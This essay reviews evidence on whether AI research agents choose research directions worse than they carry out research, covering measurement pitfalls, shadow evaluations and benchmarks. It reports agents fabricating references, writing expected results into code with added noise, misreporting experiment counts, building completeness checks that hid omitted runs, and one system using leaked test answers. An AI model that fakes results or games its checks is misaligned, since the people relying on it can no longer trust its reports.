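# Are AI agents really worse at choosing research directions than at carrying out research, or does measurement make it look so?

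## What the gap is, and what could produce it falsely

An AI research agent is a language model that works through a research task on its own, over many steps, using a computer. The model writes text and code. Software called the scaffold gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and runs it in a loop in which it acts, gets the result and acts again. The computer usually has graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which people train AI systems. For example, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw on a Linux machine. The agent had web access and a budget for GPU time, and it could hand work to subagents.

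AI agents now do much of the programming in machine-learning research, but several groups of researchers say these agents are poor at deciding what to program. That would matter a lot, because an agent can propose far more experiments than there is computing time to run. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) concludes that progress then depends mainly on which proposals get that time.

### Choosing and carrying out

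An invented project shows the difference between choosing a research direction and carrying out the research. A small language model adds two-digit numbers correctly but gets most four-digit sums wrong, and someone wants to know why.

Execution means carrying out research that somebody has already specified, by writing the code, running and debugging the experiments, and reporting the results. In the arithmetic project, this means writing the training script, finding the bug that crashes it, running it on a GPU and counting the correct sums.

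Research taste is judgment about what is worth working on and how, exercised before anyone knows the outcome. It includes problem choice, experiment choice and course correction. Problem choice is deciding which question or direction to pursue, such as spending a month on a model's errors in four-digit sums rather than on making the training run 5% faster. Experiment choice is deciding which experiment to run next on a given question and what to conclude from it. The model might fail because its training data contain too few long sums or because it reads numbers in awkward chunks. Each idea needs its own test, with enough repeat runs to tell an improvement from luck. Course correction is deciding during the project whether the evidence suffices, and whether to persist, change approach or start over. If adding long sums makes no difference in the first run, a researcher might repeat the run,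 add ten times as many sums, test the chunking idea or drop the whole question.

AI researchers also distinguish strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to work on it. Experiment choice is tactical, and so is most course correction, but deciding whether to abandon the problem is strategic.

Taste and execution are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. An agent that draws a conclusion from a single training run has chosen its experiment badly, while an agent that runs five supposedly separate runs with a bug that makes them identical has executed badly. The final table may look equally worthless in both cases, so a marker who sees only the table cannot tell which skill failed.

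Papers also differ in what they count as taste. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice of what to read. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) concentrates on which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines taste broadly, from picking problems to interpreting results, but measures only the experimental part. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about taste because they measured different parts of it.

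Execution and taste are also often marked in different ways, which alone is a reason to compare them carefully. Execution can often be tested with a verifiable task, one whose result a program can score against a fixed metric. Part of the arithmetic project is such a task, since the agent has to raise the share of correct four-digit sums as far as possible in eight hours. An agent can attempt this with a simple loop like autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. As *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes it, the agent changes the training code, trains briefly and keeps the change only if the metric improves. The agent doesn't need to judge whether four-digit sums are worth studying. To assess whether a question is worth studying, evaluators mostly rely on human judges or on what other researchers later did.

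### A difference between two differences

Stated precisely, the claim is that, relative to human researchers, agents stand lower at choosing than at executing. "Agents choose badly" is a different claim, since people choose badly too. "Agents choose worse than people" also falls short, since agents might execute worse than people by just as much. The claim needs four quantities, the agent's and the human's level at each skill:

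gap = (agent's execution − human execution) − (agent's choosing − human choosing)

The subtraction makes sense only if both brackets are in the same units, and raw test scores are not. Suppose human researchers complete 98% of a set of coding tasks and agents complete 90%, while on another test humans pick the best of five experiments 60% of the time and agents 45%. The agents trail by 8 percentage points at executing and 15 at choosing, so they look worse at choosing. But they fail five times as often as humans at executing (10% against 2%) and less than one and a half times as often at choosing (55% against 40%), so by the ratio of failure rates they look worse at executing.

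Psychologists call a difference between differences removable if a change of scale can make it disappear. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a 100 km drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14, so the two increases are equal in speed but unequal in time. A crossover, where one party is ahead on one task and behind on the other, survives every change of scale. If an agent beats a typical researcher at executing research but loses to the same researcher at choosing directions, the gap is therefore not removable. If the agent is behind on both, whether it is further behind at choosing depends on the scale.

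One workable common scale is the percentile among researchers. An invented example, used throughout the rival explanations below, is an agent at the 80th percentile in execution and the 30th in choosing directions. The median researcher is at 50 on both by definition, so the gap is (80 − 50) − (30 − 50) = 50 points. Percentiles depend only on rank order, so re-marking a test in other units doesn't change them. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because equal differences in percentile can reflect unequal differences in ability. If ability follows a bell curve, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes roughly a quarter of the improvement needed to move from the 89th to the 99th.

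Another candidate is the compute multiplier, which Jaffe and Sherburn use. It is the experimental compute an expert needs to reach a score, divided by the compute the model needs to reach it. If the expert took 20 GPU-hours to reach the arithmetic score and the model took 10, the multiplier is 2. The unit is easy to interpret, but it applies only where there is a score to reach, so it is of little use for measuring problem choice.

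Even with a common scale, the two tests can differ in how sharply they separate strong performers from weak ones. Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, warned that such a difference may make people appear to have a deficit in one ability. If the marks on a test of choosing research directions are nearly random, everyone's rank moves towards the middle on average, and an agent that belongs at the 80th percentile would land, on average, somewhere between the 50th and 80th. Random marking could therefore produce a false gap of up to 30 percentile points, but it would take some bias against the agent to lower its average rank to the 30th percentile.

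### Five ways to get the fifty points wrong

**Contamination** is the presence of a test's problems or solutions in a model's training data or online where the model can find them. An agent that has read a blog post on how to repair four-digit addition will look like a superb engineer when given that task. On new tasks it might rank only at the 60th percentile in execution, which would make the gap 30 points instead of 50. If contamination inflates the gap, agents should fall sharply in the ranking when they move from old tasks to newly written ones of the same difficulty. If they keep their rank on tasks written after the model was trained, with no solutions online, this explanation becomes doubtful.

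**An unrepresentative human baseline.** The human baseline is the human performance with which evaluators compare an agent's score. Execution tests might use volunteers with eight hours and an unfamiliar codebase, while tests of choosing use researchers who have written good papers and thought about the question for months. Against the same mixed group of researchers, our agent might stand at 65 on execution and 45 on choosing, a gap of 20. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) sensibly recommends giving people the same tasks, instructions and tools as the machine. Its recommendation to sample adults in general doesn't suit this comparison, because most adults could neither choose a direction for the arithmetic project nor carry it out, and the agent would come out near the top on both. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026)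 also takes the whole world as its reference, but on a logarithmic scale, which keeps rare levels of skill apart. If the gap shrinks when the same researchers take both tests under the agent's conditions, that would suggest the baseline contributed to it. A gap that persists under those conditions, against both junior and senior researchers, would be evidence of a real difference.

**A poor scaffold.** Under-elicitation is a test result below what the model could achieve with better prompts, tools, time or budget. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) discusses an older version of this point, Firestone's distinction between performance and competence, which holds that the way someone administers a task can hide an ability that is there. For example, a scaffold that requires a finished report by Friday and has no step for comparing plans would hurt choosing but hardly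 affect debugging. With a better scaffold, the agent's score for choosing might rise from 30 to 55, which would halve the gap if execution stayed at 80. If both scores rose equally, the gap would remain. This explanation is therefore more plausible if a change of scaffold or budget helps choosing much more than executing, and less plausible if the agent makes the same bad choices under several quite different scaffolds.

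A reader commenting on *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the essay accompanying the paper by Kirgis and colleagues, objected that such an evaluation measures the model and the scaffold together, and that budgeting time or deciding when work is good enough may belong to the scaffold. That objection is fair if the claim is about models, but someone deciding whether to hand a project to an agent has to judge the model and scaffold together.

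**Lost coherence.** A model can hold only so much text in working memory. When the record of a long run outgrows it, the scaffold usually performs context compaction, which replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. On the fourth day of the arithmetic project, the summary might read "extra long sums did not help" and omit that this rested on one short run. The agent then rules out the right answer, and an observer blames bad judgment. If the same model would stand at 50 in choosing when given the full record, memory loss accounts for 20 points of the 50-point gap. If lost coherence is the cause, mistakes should cluster late in runs and after compactions, and they should mostly disappear when someone gives a fresh copy of the model the complete record. Lost coherence could explain much of the weakness in course correction, but almost none of a weak first choice of problem. Bad choices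 in the first hour, or on short questions that fit easily into memory, would need another cause.

**An unfair standard of success.** Most research ideas fail, whoever proposes them. If the base rate, meaning the share of ideas that succeed when somebody tries them, is one in ten, then an agent whose explanations of the arithmetic failure are wrong nine times in ten is an average chooser. A marker who only counts successes will still call it a poor one, especially if the marker knows human research through published papers, which rarely include failed attempts. With the right standard, our agent might move from 30 to 50. Execution mostly avoids this problem, since a competent person can usually get a script to run. To test this explanation, people could try human ideas and agents' ideas in the same way and mark the results without knowing who proposed each idea. Equal failure rates would support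 the explanation, while clearly better results for the human ideas would count against it.

Five independent errors of 10 points each would account for the whole 50-point gap, so no single error needs to be large. In practice they would overlap. A scaffold that summarises carelessly, for example, is a case of both under-elicitation and lost coherence, so simply adding up the corrections would count some of the error twice. Some errors could also make the gap look smaller than it is. A test that asks which of two published methods worked better may be contaminated too, which would inflate the agent's score for choosing, and a clumsy scaffold can lower its score for execution.

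### A real gap need not last

If the gap survives all of this, it is real for current agents, but it could plausibly be temporary because of how they are trained. Developers improve models by rewarding them for results that a program can check, and checking whether code works takes seconds or minutes. Finding out whether a research direction was good can take days of GPU time or far longer, so the feedback that made agents good at coding is scarce for choosing directions. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the leading laboratories may not yet be training directly for experimental taste. In the essay accompanying the Kirgis paper, the writers call their findings tentative and say they want to measure how quickly better training and scaffolds overcome the limitations.

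If a scaffold that narrows the gap already existed and the evaluators didn't use it, the measured gap was partly false. If nobody had invented such a scaffold yet, the gap was real when they measured it but may close later.

### Who says there is a gap

Kirgis and colleagues assert the gap most directly, based on shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result. They attribute the weakness mainly to how agents judge evidence and correct course, and less to their initial ideas. Zhong and colleagues also believe there is a gap, but they place it in the step from a general direction to a concrete approach. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) argue that models are worse than experienced researchers at judging research proposals.

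The main doubters are Jaffe and Sherburn, whose benchmark separates choosing experiments from coding them. They dispute that the best current models trail experts at choosing experiments, but say they did not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. Their view and that of Kirgis and colleagues could both be correct if agents have become good at choosing the next experiment to improve a fixed score but remain poor at noticing that the whole approach has failed.

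## Agents given whole open-ended research projects

Kirgis and colleagues base their case for a gap on two projects that agents carried from a research question to a finished paper. The team wanted tasks that no program could score, which ruled out most benchmarks. They also distrusted the usual alternative of sending AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them. When the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, gave one set of submissions to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. To avoid both problems, the team used shadow evaluations, in which agents work on questions from unpublished papers and those papers' own authors mark the results.

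### Two questions from unpublished papers

The first question came from what the team calls the Personas paper, which is about the stable styles of behaviour a language model can take on. The question was whether researchers can break such a persona into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The main existing alternative, activation steering, leaves the weights unchanged and alters the intermediate values the model computes as it runs. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits can be combined independently, and at least one test of a behaviour it had not trained for.

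The second question came from the TabPFN paper, about models that make predictions from tables. Such a model reads rows with known labels, for example patients with known diagnoses, and then labels new rows in a single pass without further training. If the new patients come from a different hospital, its accuracy may fall without anyone noticing, because the true diagnoses arrive late or never. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly. The detector also had to use some property specific to these models.

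The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and they helped set the budgets. Both agents ran Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw with reasoning effort at extra high. Each had 120 hours (later extended to 144), $3,000 for model calls, and separate GPU credit, and could check how much of each remained at any time. A subagent served as referee and saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing services.

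Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw that crashed sessions, gave the agents the extra 24 hours after the agents handed in drafts that their own referee rated "weak reject", and asked for a more readable rewrite. David Africa then reviewed the Personas attempt, and Viet Nguyen reviewed the TabPFN attempt, as they would a conference submission.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
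|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

### Good engineering, bad papers

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments over hundreds of GPU-hours, fetched reviews through the web and by email, and wrote code that reproduced every result in their papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Subagents invented or misreported a result five times, and the main agent caught it each time. The team found no sign in the logs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a better story.

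This was better than the team had expected. Twelve collaborators had filled in a forecast survey before they saw any results, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question thought at least one agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. Their forecasts for the papers were closer, with a median estimate of a 30% chance of a weak accept or better.

Both reviewers were also impressed by the literature searches and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. Africa found one result in the Personas attempt significant. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, and the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

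The TabPFN project, for example, had working code and sensible first ideas but ended in a strong reject. The agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out by hour 14. It had looked for warning signs inside the model, such as in the model's attention to the labelled rows. Its tests used real tables with artificial shifts in the data. When it found no internal signal that worked, it argued that none could, and it committed to a paper on that negative result 40 hours earlier than planned, with more than 100 hours left.

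The agent spent them on the negative paper. It repaired the crashing machines, wrote a draft and went through ten rounds of AI review and revision, each ending in a weak reject. A repeat of the experiment on a second model seemed to overturn the negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It declared the work finished with three and a half hours left. Kirgis and colleagues granted the extension about an hour before the deadline, and the agent submitted its final version with two hours of the extra day left. Its referee still rated the paper a weak reject, and 59% of the $3,000 was unspent.

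Nguyen's main objection was that going from a few failed signals to the claim that no signal could work was "a huge leap". The paper did offer one detector, which used only the model's outputs. It scored 0.76 on artificial shifts but only 0.60 on real ones. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nguyen thought the detector was either an existing method or part of another one.

The Personas agent stopped exploring even sooner. It planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but ended its exploration after five hours, when the first had produced some basic positive results. It then hoped to show that the traits carried over to behaviours it had not trained, but dropped that claim after one early test and extended the negative finding to models of several sizes. Later it compared the method with activation steering, giving both the same training budget, and the result overturned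 the paper's headline claim. It finished with almost two thirds of its model budget left.

Africa's complaints were mostly about the choice of experiments. The agent had picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and its results did not hold up when it tested ten. It trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list, so a model that had only learned the vocabulary would have scored well.

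### First ideas and later decisions

In both projects, the trouble began after the first ideas. Nguyen wrote that in his experience the internal signals the agent tried do not work, so the agent's negative results may well have been correct. But his team had started from similar ideas and still reached a result they were willing to submit. The two projects differed in how they corrected course once the obvious ideas had failed.

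The referee subagent never recommended acceptance in any of the fifteen rounds of review, and the AI reviews raised many of the points that the human reviewers made later. The last self-review of the Personas paper described its traits as hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case". The agents responded by narrowing their claims, adding caveats, repeating experiments and adding robustness checks. Neither dropped its approach and started again, although they could have handed the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

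However, the AI reviews listed the fatal objections alongside many trivial ones, and they mostly recommended "weak reject" where the human experts recommended "reject" or "strong reject". One of the outside services, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it, but say they cannot tell, since both papers were bad and a referee that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

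Besides correcting course badly, the agents chose some experiments poorly. For example, they tested a detector on artificial shifts when real ones were available, and they measured a personality trait with a word list. These choices made later ones worse. Because the agents began with their most ambitious hypotheses, their habit of rejecting ideas on thin evidence eliminated the best ideas first.

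Lost coherence explains some of this, but probably not the main part. The agents did forget instructions as the days passed. For example, both papers exceeded the page limit, and only one agent used the paid review that the team had given it. But they settled on their directions at about hour 5 and hour 14, with most of the run still ahead. The OpenClaw bug also provides a rough check, because each crash made an agent lose some of its accumulated context. There were 14 crashes in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, but the team saw no matching difference in the failures or in the quality of the papers.

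The finding that the first ideas were good also rests on just two questions. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) used 152 papers that the AI conference ICLR had selected for talks, and found that agents given comparable research context often failed to reach the human authors' key decisions. A different decision need not be worse, but the result makes it less safe to assume that agents usually start where good researchers do.

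### The rerun with another model and scaffold

A poor scaffold could also explain the results, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold OpenAI makes for its own models. They kept the time and money the same. If the agent stopped early, the software had another copy of the model review the paper, then gave the agent the review and restarted it.

The new agent also contributed nothing new, reported a negative finding and ran experiments that were too small. Its one improvement was finding and using a dataset with a real shift. It budgeted badly in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying one hypothesis after another. It had only a few hundred dollars left for writing when almost 100 hours remained.

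The rerun makes it unlikely that the failures came from a defect specific to OpenClaw or Opus 4.8. But the model and the scaffold both changed, so their effects can't be separated. A better model could have offset a worse scaffold, for instance, and the team spent less time adapting Codex than OpenClaw. They also gave the new agent nearly all the same instructions, so a fault in the instructions would have affected both runs. The rerun was also a single run on one question, and the two published author reviews are of the Opus papers.

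The result may depend on how much the model reasons. In pilot runs with reasoning switched off, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and produced papers that Kirgis and colleagues didn't consider worth sending to the authors. The team also asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, to read the logs of those pilots and improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on single examples and, in the team's view, missed the fundamental problems.

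The same group had seen a much better outcome on an engineering project. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reported that an older model, Opus 4.6, had built and released an iPhone app on its own in a similar OpenClaw set-up. That makes it harder to attribute the worse research outcome entirely to the scaffold, but building an app differs from research in many ways besides the amount of judgment it takes.

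### How much two rejections can prove

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. Both questions were also demanding. The TabPFN agent had to design, justify in theory and test a detector that would not work as well on other models, and an agent might do much better on a modest extension of existing work. No one ran the matching test on humans. Conferences reject many human papers too, and the authors had worked for months, while the agents had six days, so the scores of 2 and 1 rate the agents' papers but don't show how the agents compare with human researchers. In the gap formula, the evaluation estimates the agent's levels at choosing and executing, but neither human level.

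The reviewers could have been biased, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the evaluation. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team that ran it, was also an author of the original TabPFN paper. Africa complained in a note, which he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". That complaint reflects the kind of preference that could bias a review, but readers can check most of the specific objections without sharing it. For example, it is a mistake to infer an impossibility from a few failed signals. The AI referees, which had no paper of their own on the question, also made several of the same complaints.

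The team required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative result. An agent that correctly concluded it had failed would still have had to write up the failure. The requirement doesn't explain why the agent reached that conclusion on the first day and then left most of its money unspent.

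The core team declares its prior beliefs. Some members are known for arguing that AI systems are unlikely to start improving themselves at a runaway pace any time soon, and a finding that agents can't do open-ended research suits that position. Such beliefs could have influenced the diagnosis, because people had to read the logs and decide what had gone wrong. Seven of the twelve forecasters had expected creativity and judgment to be the most likely cause of failure, while one had named execution, and people tend to find what they expect. To its credit, the team recruited collaborators who disagreed with it and published their reviews and survey results. The team also says in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that it would like to have "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future.

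The coauthors disagreed about the cause. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others blamed poor reasoning or "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agents fixed on an early conclusion and could no longer take in evidence against it. A locked-in agent might recover if a fresh copy took over the project, but a fresh copy of an uncreative agent would run out of ideas just as quickly. The agents hardly ever tried a restart in the two runs, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

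The team could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The results therefore concern the models that outsiders could use for this work in the summer of 2026.

### Agents that choose their own question

The shadow evaluations did not test problem choice, because people supplied the questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues left that choice to the agents in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026). Their set-up, ResearchArena, gives an agent only a field, such as computer vision or operating system design, and some short guidelines. The agent searches the literature, proposes a testable hypothesis, plans and runs the experiments, and writes the paper. Three agents each made three attempts in each of 13 fields, producing 117 papers. These projects were much smaller than those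 in the shadow evaluations. The average run took 4 to 13 hours, depending on the agent, and a paper cost about $9.

Zhang and colleagues first had the Stanford Agentic Reviewer score the papers on ICLR's ten-point scale, using only the manuscripts. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs. Finally, two of the human authors inspected each paper and its files.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
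|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper does not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Has fabricated references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few or too narrow experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Work departs from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The manuscript scores are weak evidence of quality, because the automatic reviewer could hardly tell good papers from bad. It gave 200 human submissions to ICLR a weighted average of 5.42, slightly below Claude Code's average. Human reviewers had scored the accepted submissions 1.52 points above the rejected ones, but the automatic reviewer put them only 0.25 points apart. When Zhang and colleagues turned its comments into decisions, it accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected and 41% of Claude Code's.

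All three agents scored lower once reviewers could see the code. In one paper, Claude Code claimed to have tested 87 benchmark programs, but the files supported only 20. In another, Kimi Code had written the expected results into the program and added random variation to them to produce the measurements it reported. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

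They also say that the agents' work remains far below human work, but the evidence for this is thinner. The reviewers with access to the code did not score any human papers, so nobody knows how far human scores would have dropped under the same inspection. The scores also depend heavily on the reviewer. Across the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average of 2.9 and Kimi Code 5.7. The direct findings about mismatched numbers and fabricated references do not have this problem.

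ResearchArena gives only partial support to the idea that agents execute well and choose badly. Human inspectors found about half of the papers too thin, for example because a study used only one small dataset, which is a bad choice of experiment. But agents also reported numbers that their code never produced and left out comparisons they had planned, which are failures to carry out and report the research. The balance between these two kinds of failure varied a lot between agents. Codex was careful but unambitious and planned about six experiments per project, while Kimi Code planned 13 and faked many of them.

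We can learn less about problem choice from this study than its design suggests. The human inspectors did not assess novelty because they considered it too subjective, and the AI reviewers gave every agent its lowest mark for experimental rigour rather than for novelty. Some individual cases are still informative. For example, Claude Code wrote a paper on data cleaning that closely resembled an existing study, ShapleyPipe, but neither cited it nor compared its results with it. Anyone who knew of that study would have chosen a different project, or at least a different comparison.

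Zhang and colleagues argue that the agents were limited by their ability to design experiments rather than by a shortage of computing power. They reran Codex on the eight GPU-based fields with the same budget but on H100 chips, which are much faster than the A6000 used in the main experiment. The average score fell from 4.50 to 4.26. Scores rose in three fields, fell in four and stayed the same in one.

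Faster chips evidently didn't help Codex, but that doesn't show that the agents were limited by judgment rather than computing power. Codex planned the fewest experiments of the three agents and often called its own work a pilot study, so it was the least likely to use extra capacity. Claude Code might have been different, since its experiments were too thin in 33% of its GPU papers but only 13% of the papers that needed no GPU. That could be a sign of scarce computing power, although Zhang and colleagues point out that GPU topics also call for broader experiments. With only three papers per field, a difference of a quarter of a point is hard to tell from chance. Even if computing power wasn't the limit, the cause could be the minimal scaffold rather than the model's judgment.

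*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) gives more direct evidence on problem choice. Two newer models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed five papers in which agents had formulated the question themselves. They gave average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty, and they rated the questions at 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. We would expect sound work on unexciting questions if agents really were worse at choosing directions than at carrying out research, but five papers with no human reviewers are weak evidence.

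### Newer models on scientists' own ideas

Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations on more papers, with models including Opus 5 and Fable 5. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to nine agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to earlier papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Each scientist listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The agents saw all the conditions and had no time limit. If an agent stopped before its paper was complete, the software restarted it, up to five times.

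None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed the check for honest reporting. The standard was so strict that an agent with an independent 84% chance of meeting each of 30 conditions would meet all 30 only about once in 190 attempts. The share of conditions met is more informative, and by that measure newer models did much better. Opus 5.5 met 80% of the scientists' requirements for the research, up from 60% for Opus 4.8, and Astra met 84%, up from 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, while Opus 4.8 passed it on none. These results call for some caution because Astra, not the scientists, graded the papers, and a model may be lenient with work that resembles its own.

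The researchers read the logs of 64 runs closely. In 34 of them, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and then reported the shortfall in the paper instead of trying to fix it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol saw that its method for modelling materials missed the data-efficiency target and did worse on all three materials to which it should have transferred. It had already made substantial attempts to improve the method, but it went on to write the paper. Agents in the shadow evaluations behaved similarly when they answered criticism with caveats, and these runs show the same behaviour in other sciences and with other models. An agent's longer runs were no better than its shorter ones.

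Even more often, in 58 of the 64 runs, the agent accepted weak checks of its own work. For example, Fable 5 planned a set of experiments, left four of them out of the program that launched the runs, and then built its completeness check from that program's list, so the check missed the omission and reported 41 of 41 runs finished. This was a mistake in execution, since a scientist had already chosen the project's direction and written down what success would require. Lee and colleagues accordingly describe their result as a failure to execute scientists' ideas, although about half of the tasks also left the agent to decide which experiment would answer the question. The smooth engineering in the two shadow evaluations is therefore not reliable evidence of how well agents execute whole projects in general.

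## Scores on specified tasks, and whether contamination inflates them

Most of the evidence on how well agents carry out research comes from benchmarks of verifiable tasks, which are easy to repeat. But the solutions to these tasks are often public, and an agent can sometimes raise its score without doing the work.

### How a program marks research

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) consists of 75 tasks made from old competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. In one, entrants predict how mRNA vaccines degrade. The agent gets the description and the data, and has 24 hours and one GPU to produce a file of predictions. A program compares these with answers the agent hasn't seen, then works out where the score would have placed on the human leaderboard. The main result is the share of attempts that would have earned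 a medal. A bronze medal requires a top-10% finish if at least 1,000 teams entered, but only a top-40% finish if fewer than 250 did.

On *MLE-Bench*, the best agent in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview model in a scaffold called AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of attempts. By February 2026, two systems built mainly on Google's Gemini 3 Pro were on the leaderboard with scores of 61.3%. Another system, Disarray, scored 77.8%, but its developers had acknowledged that it used leaked test answers.

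*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a task closer to the work of an AI laboratory. The agent receives a small language model that can continue text but hasn't learned to follow instructions. The agent has ten hours on one H100 GPU to improve the model's score on one benchmark, such as school arithmetic or writing code. It may search the web but gets no starter code or training data. Pairing each of four models with each of seven benchmarks gives 28 tasks.

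The best agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, whose trained models averaged 23.2%. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, and the versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions averaged 51.1%. Each benchmark's weight in this average is

weight = 1 / (official version's score − untrained model's score)

so closing the whole distance to the official version adds the same amount, about 6.2 points, on every benchmark. By this arithmetic, more than a third of Opus 4.6's improvement came from a single benchmark, BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly. Much of the rest may be easy to get. Showing the untrained models a few worked examples, with no training at all, already raises their average to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expect that agents could approach 30% just by teaching the models to follow instructions and put answers in the right format.

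Neither benchmark measures execution alone, because people set the goal but the agent still chooses the method. In PostTrainBench, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning (training a model on examples of good answers). Some Claude agents added a round of reinforcement learning, but otherwise the agents mostly adjusted their data and settings. Several also stopped early, with Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finishing within two or three hours, out of ten allowed. A low score could therefore come from an unambitious plan that the agent carried out well. A high score, if genuine, is evidence of decent execution and some skill at choosing experiments when there is a metric to improve.

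### Solutions the model may remember

People who do well on Kaggle often explain their methods on the site, and a model may have been trained on those explanations. Chan and colleagues looked for signs of this in several ways, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Chan and colleagues first measured how familiar each competition was to GPT-4o. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of a text given what came before, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to documents it was trained on. The researchers averaged these probabilities over each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. If memorization had raised the scores, GPT-4o should have done better on more familiar competitions, but they found no such correlation.

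They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name and any mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the new wording and 8.5% with the old. They then ran a plagiarism detector that compared the agents' code with up to 50 leading public solutions per competition, and found no copying among the medal-winning submissions.

These results are more reassuring about GPT-4o than about current agents. In AIDE, GPT-4o produced a valid submission in only 55% of attempts, so remembering a winner's idea wouldn't have helped it much. A model that can reliably build what it remembers would benefit more. The rewording also left the data unchanged, which a model may also recognise. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model could recite several rows of Kaggle's well-known Titanic dataset. A plagiarism detector can't catch a remembered strategy that the agent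 implements in new code. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue more generally that checks which alter a benchmark and measure how scores change are fragile.

A better safeguard is to use tasks newer than the model. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested ten models on four Kaggle competitions, the earliest of which opened in late October 2025, after every model's stated training cutoff. The agents had no internet access but could still do the work. On one competition, many of the models' typical scores differed by only a few ten-thousandths.

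However, the cutoffs refer to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Five of the ten models came out in December 2025, so later stages of their training could in principle have included material from the earliest competition. The tasks were small, with time limits of 4 to 20 minutes, and the instructions for the longest limit steered agents towards XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data. The results show that agents can do routine modelling on new data, but Pinchuk had no matching set of old competitions to measure how much higher they would have scored on familiar data.

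### Answers found during the test

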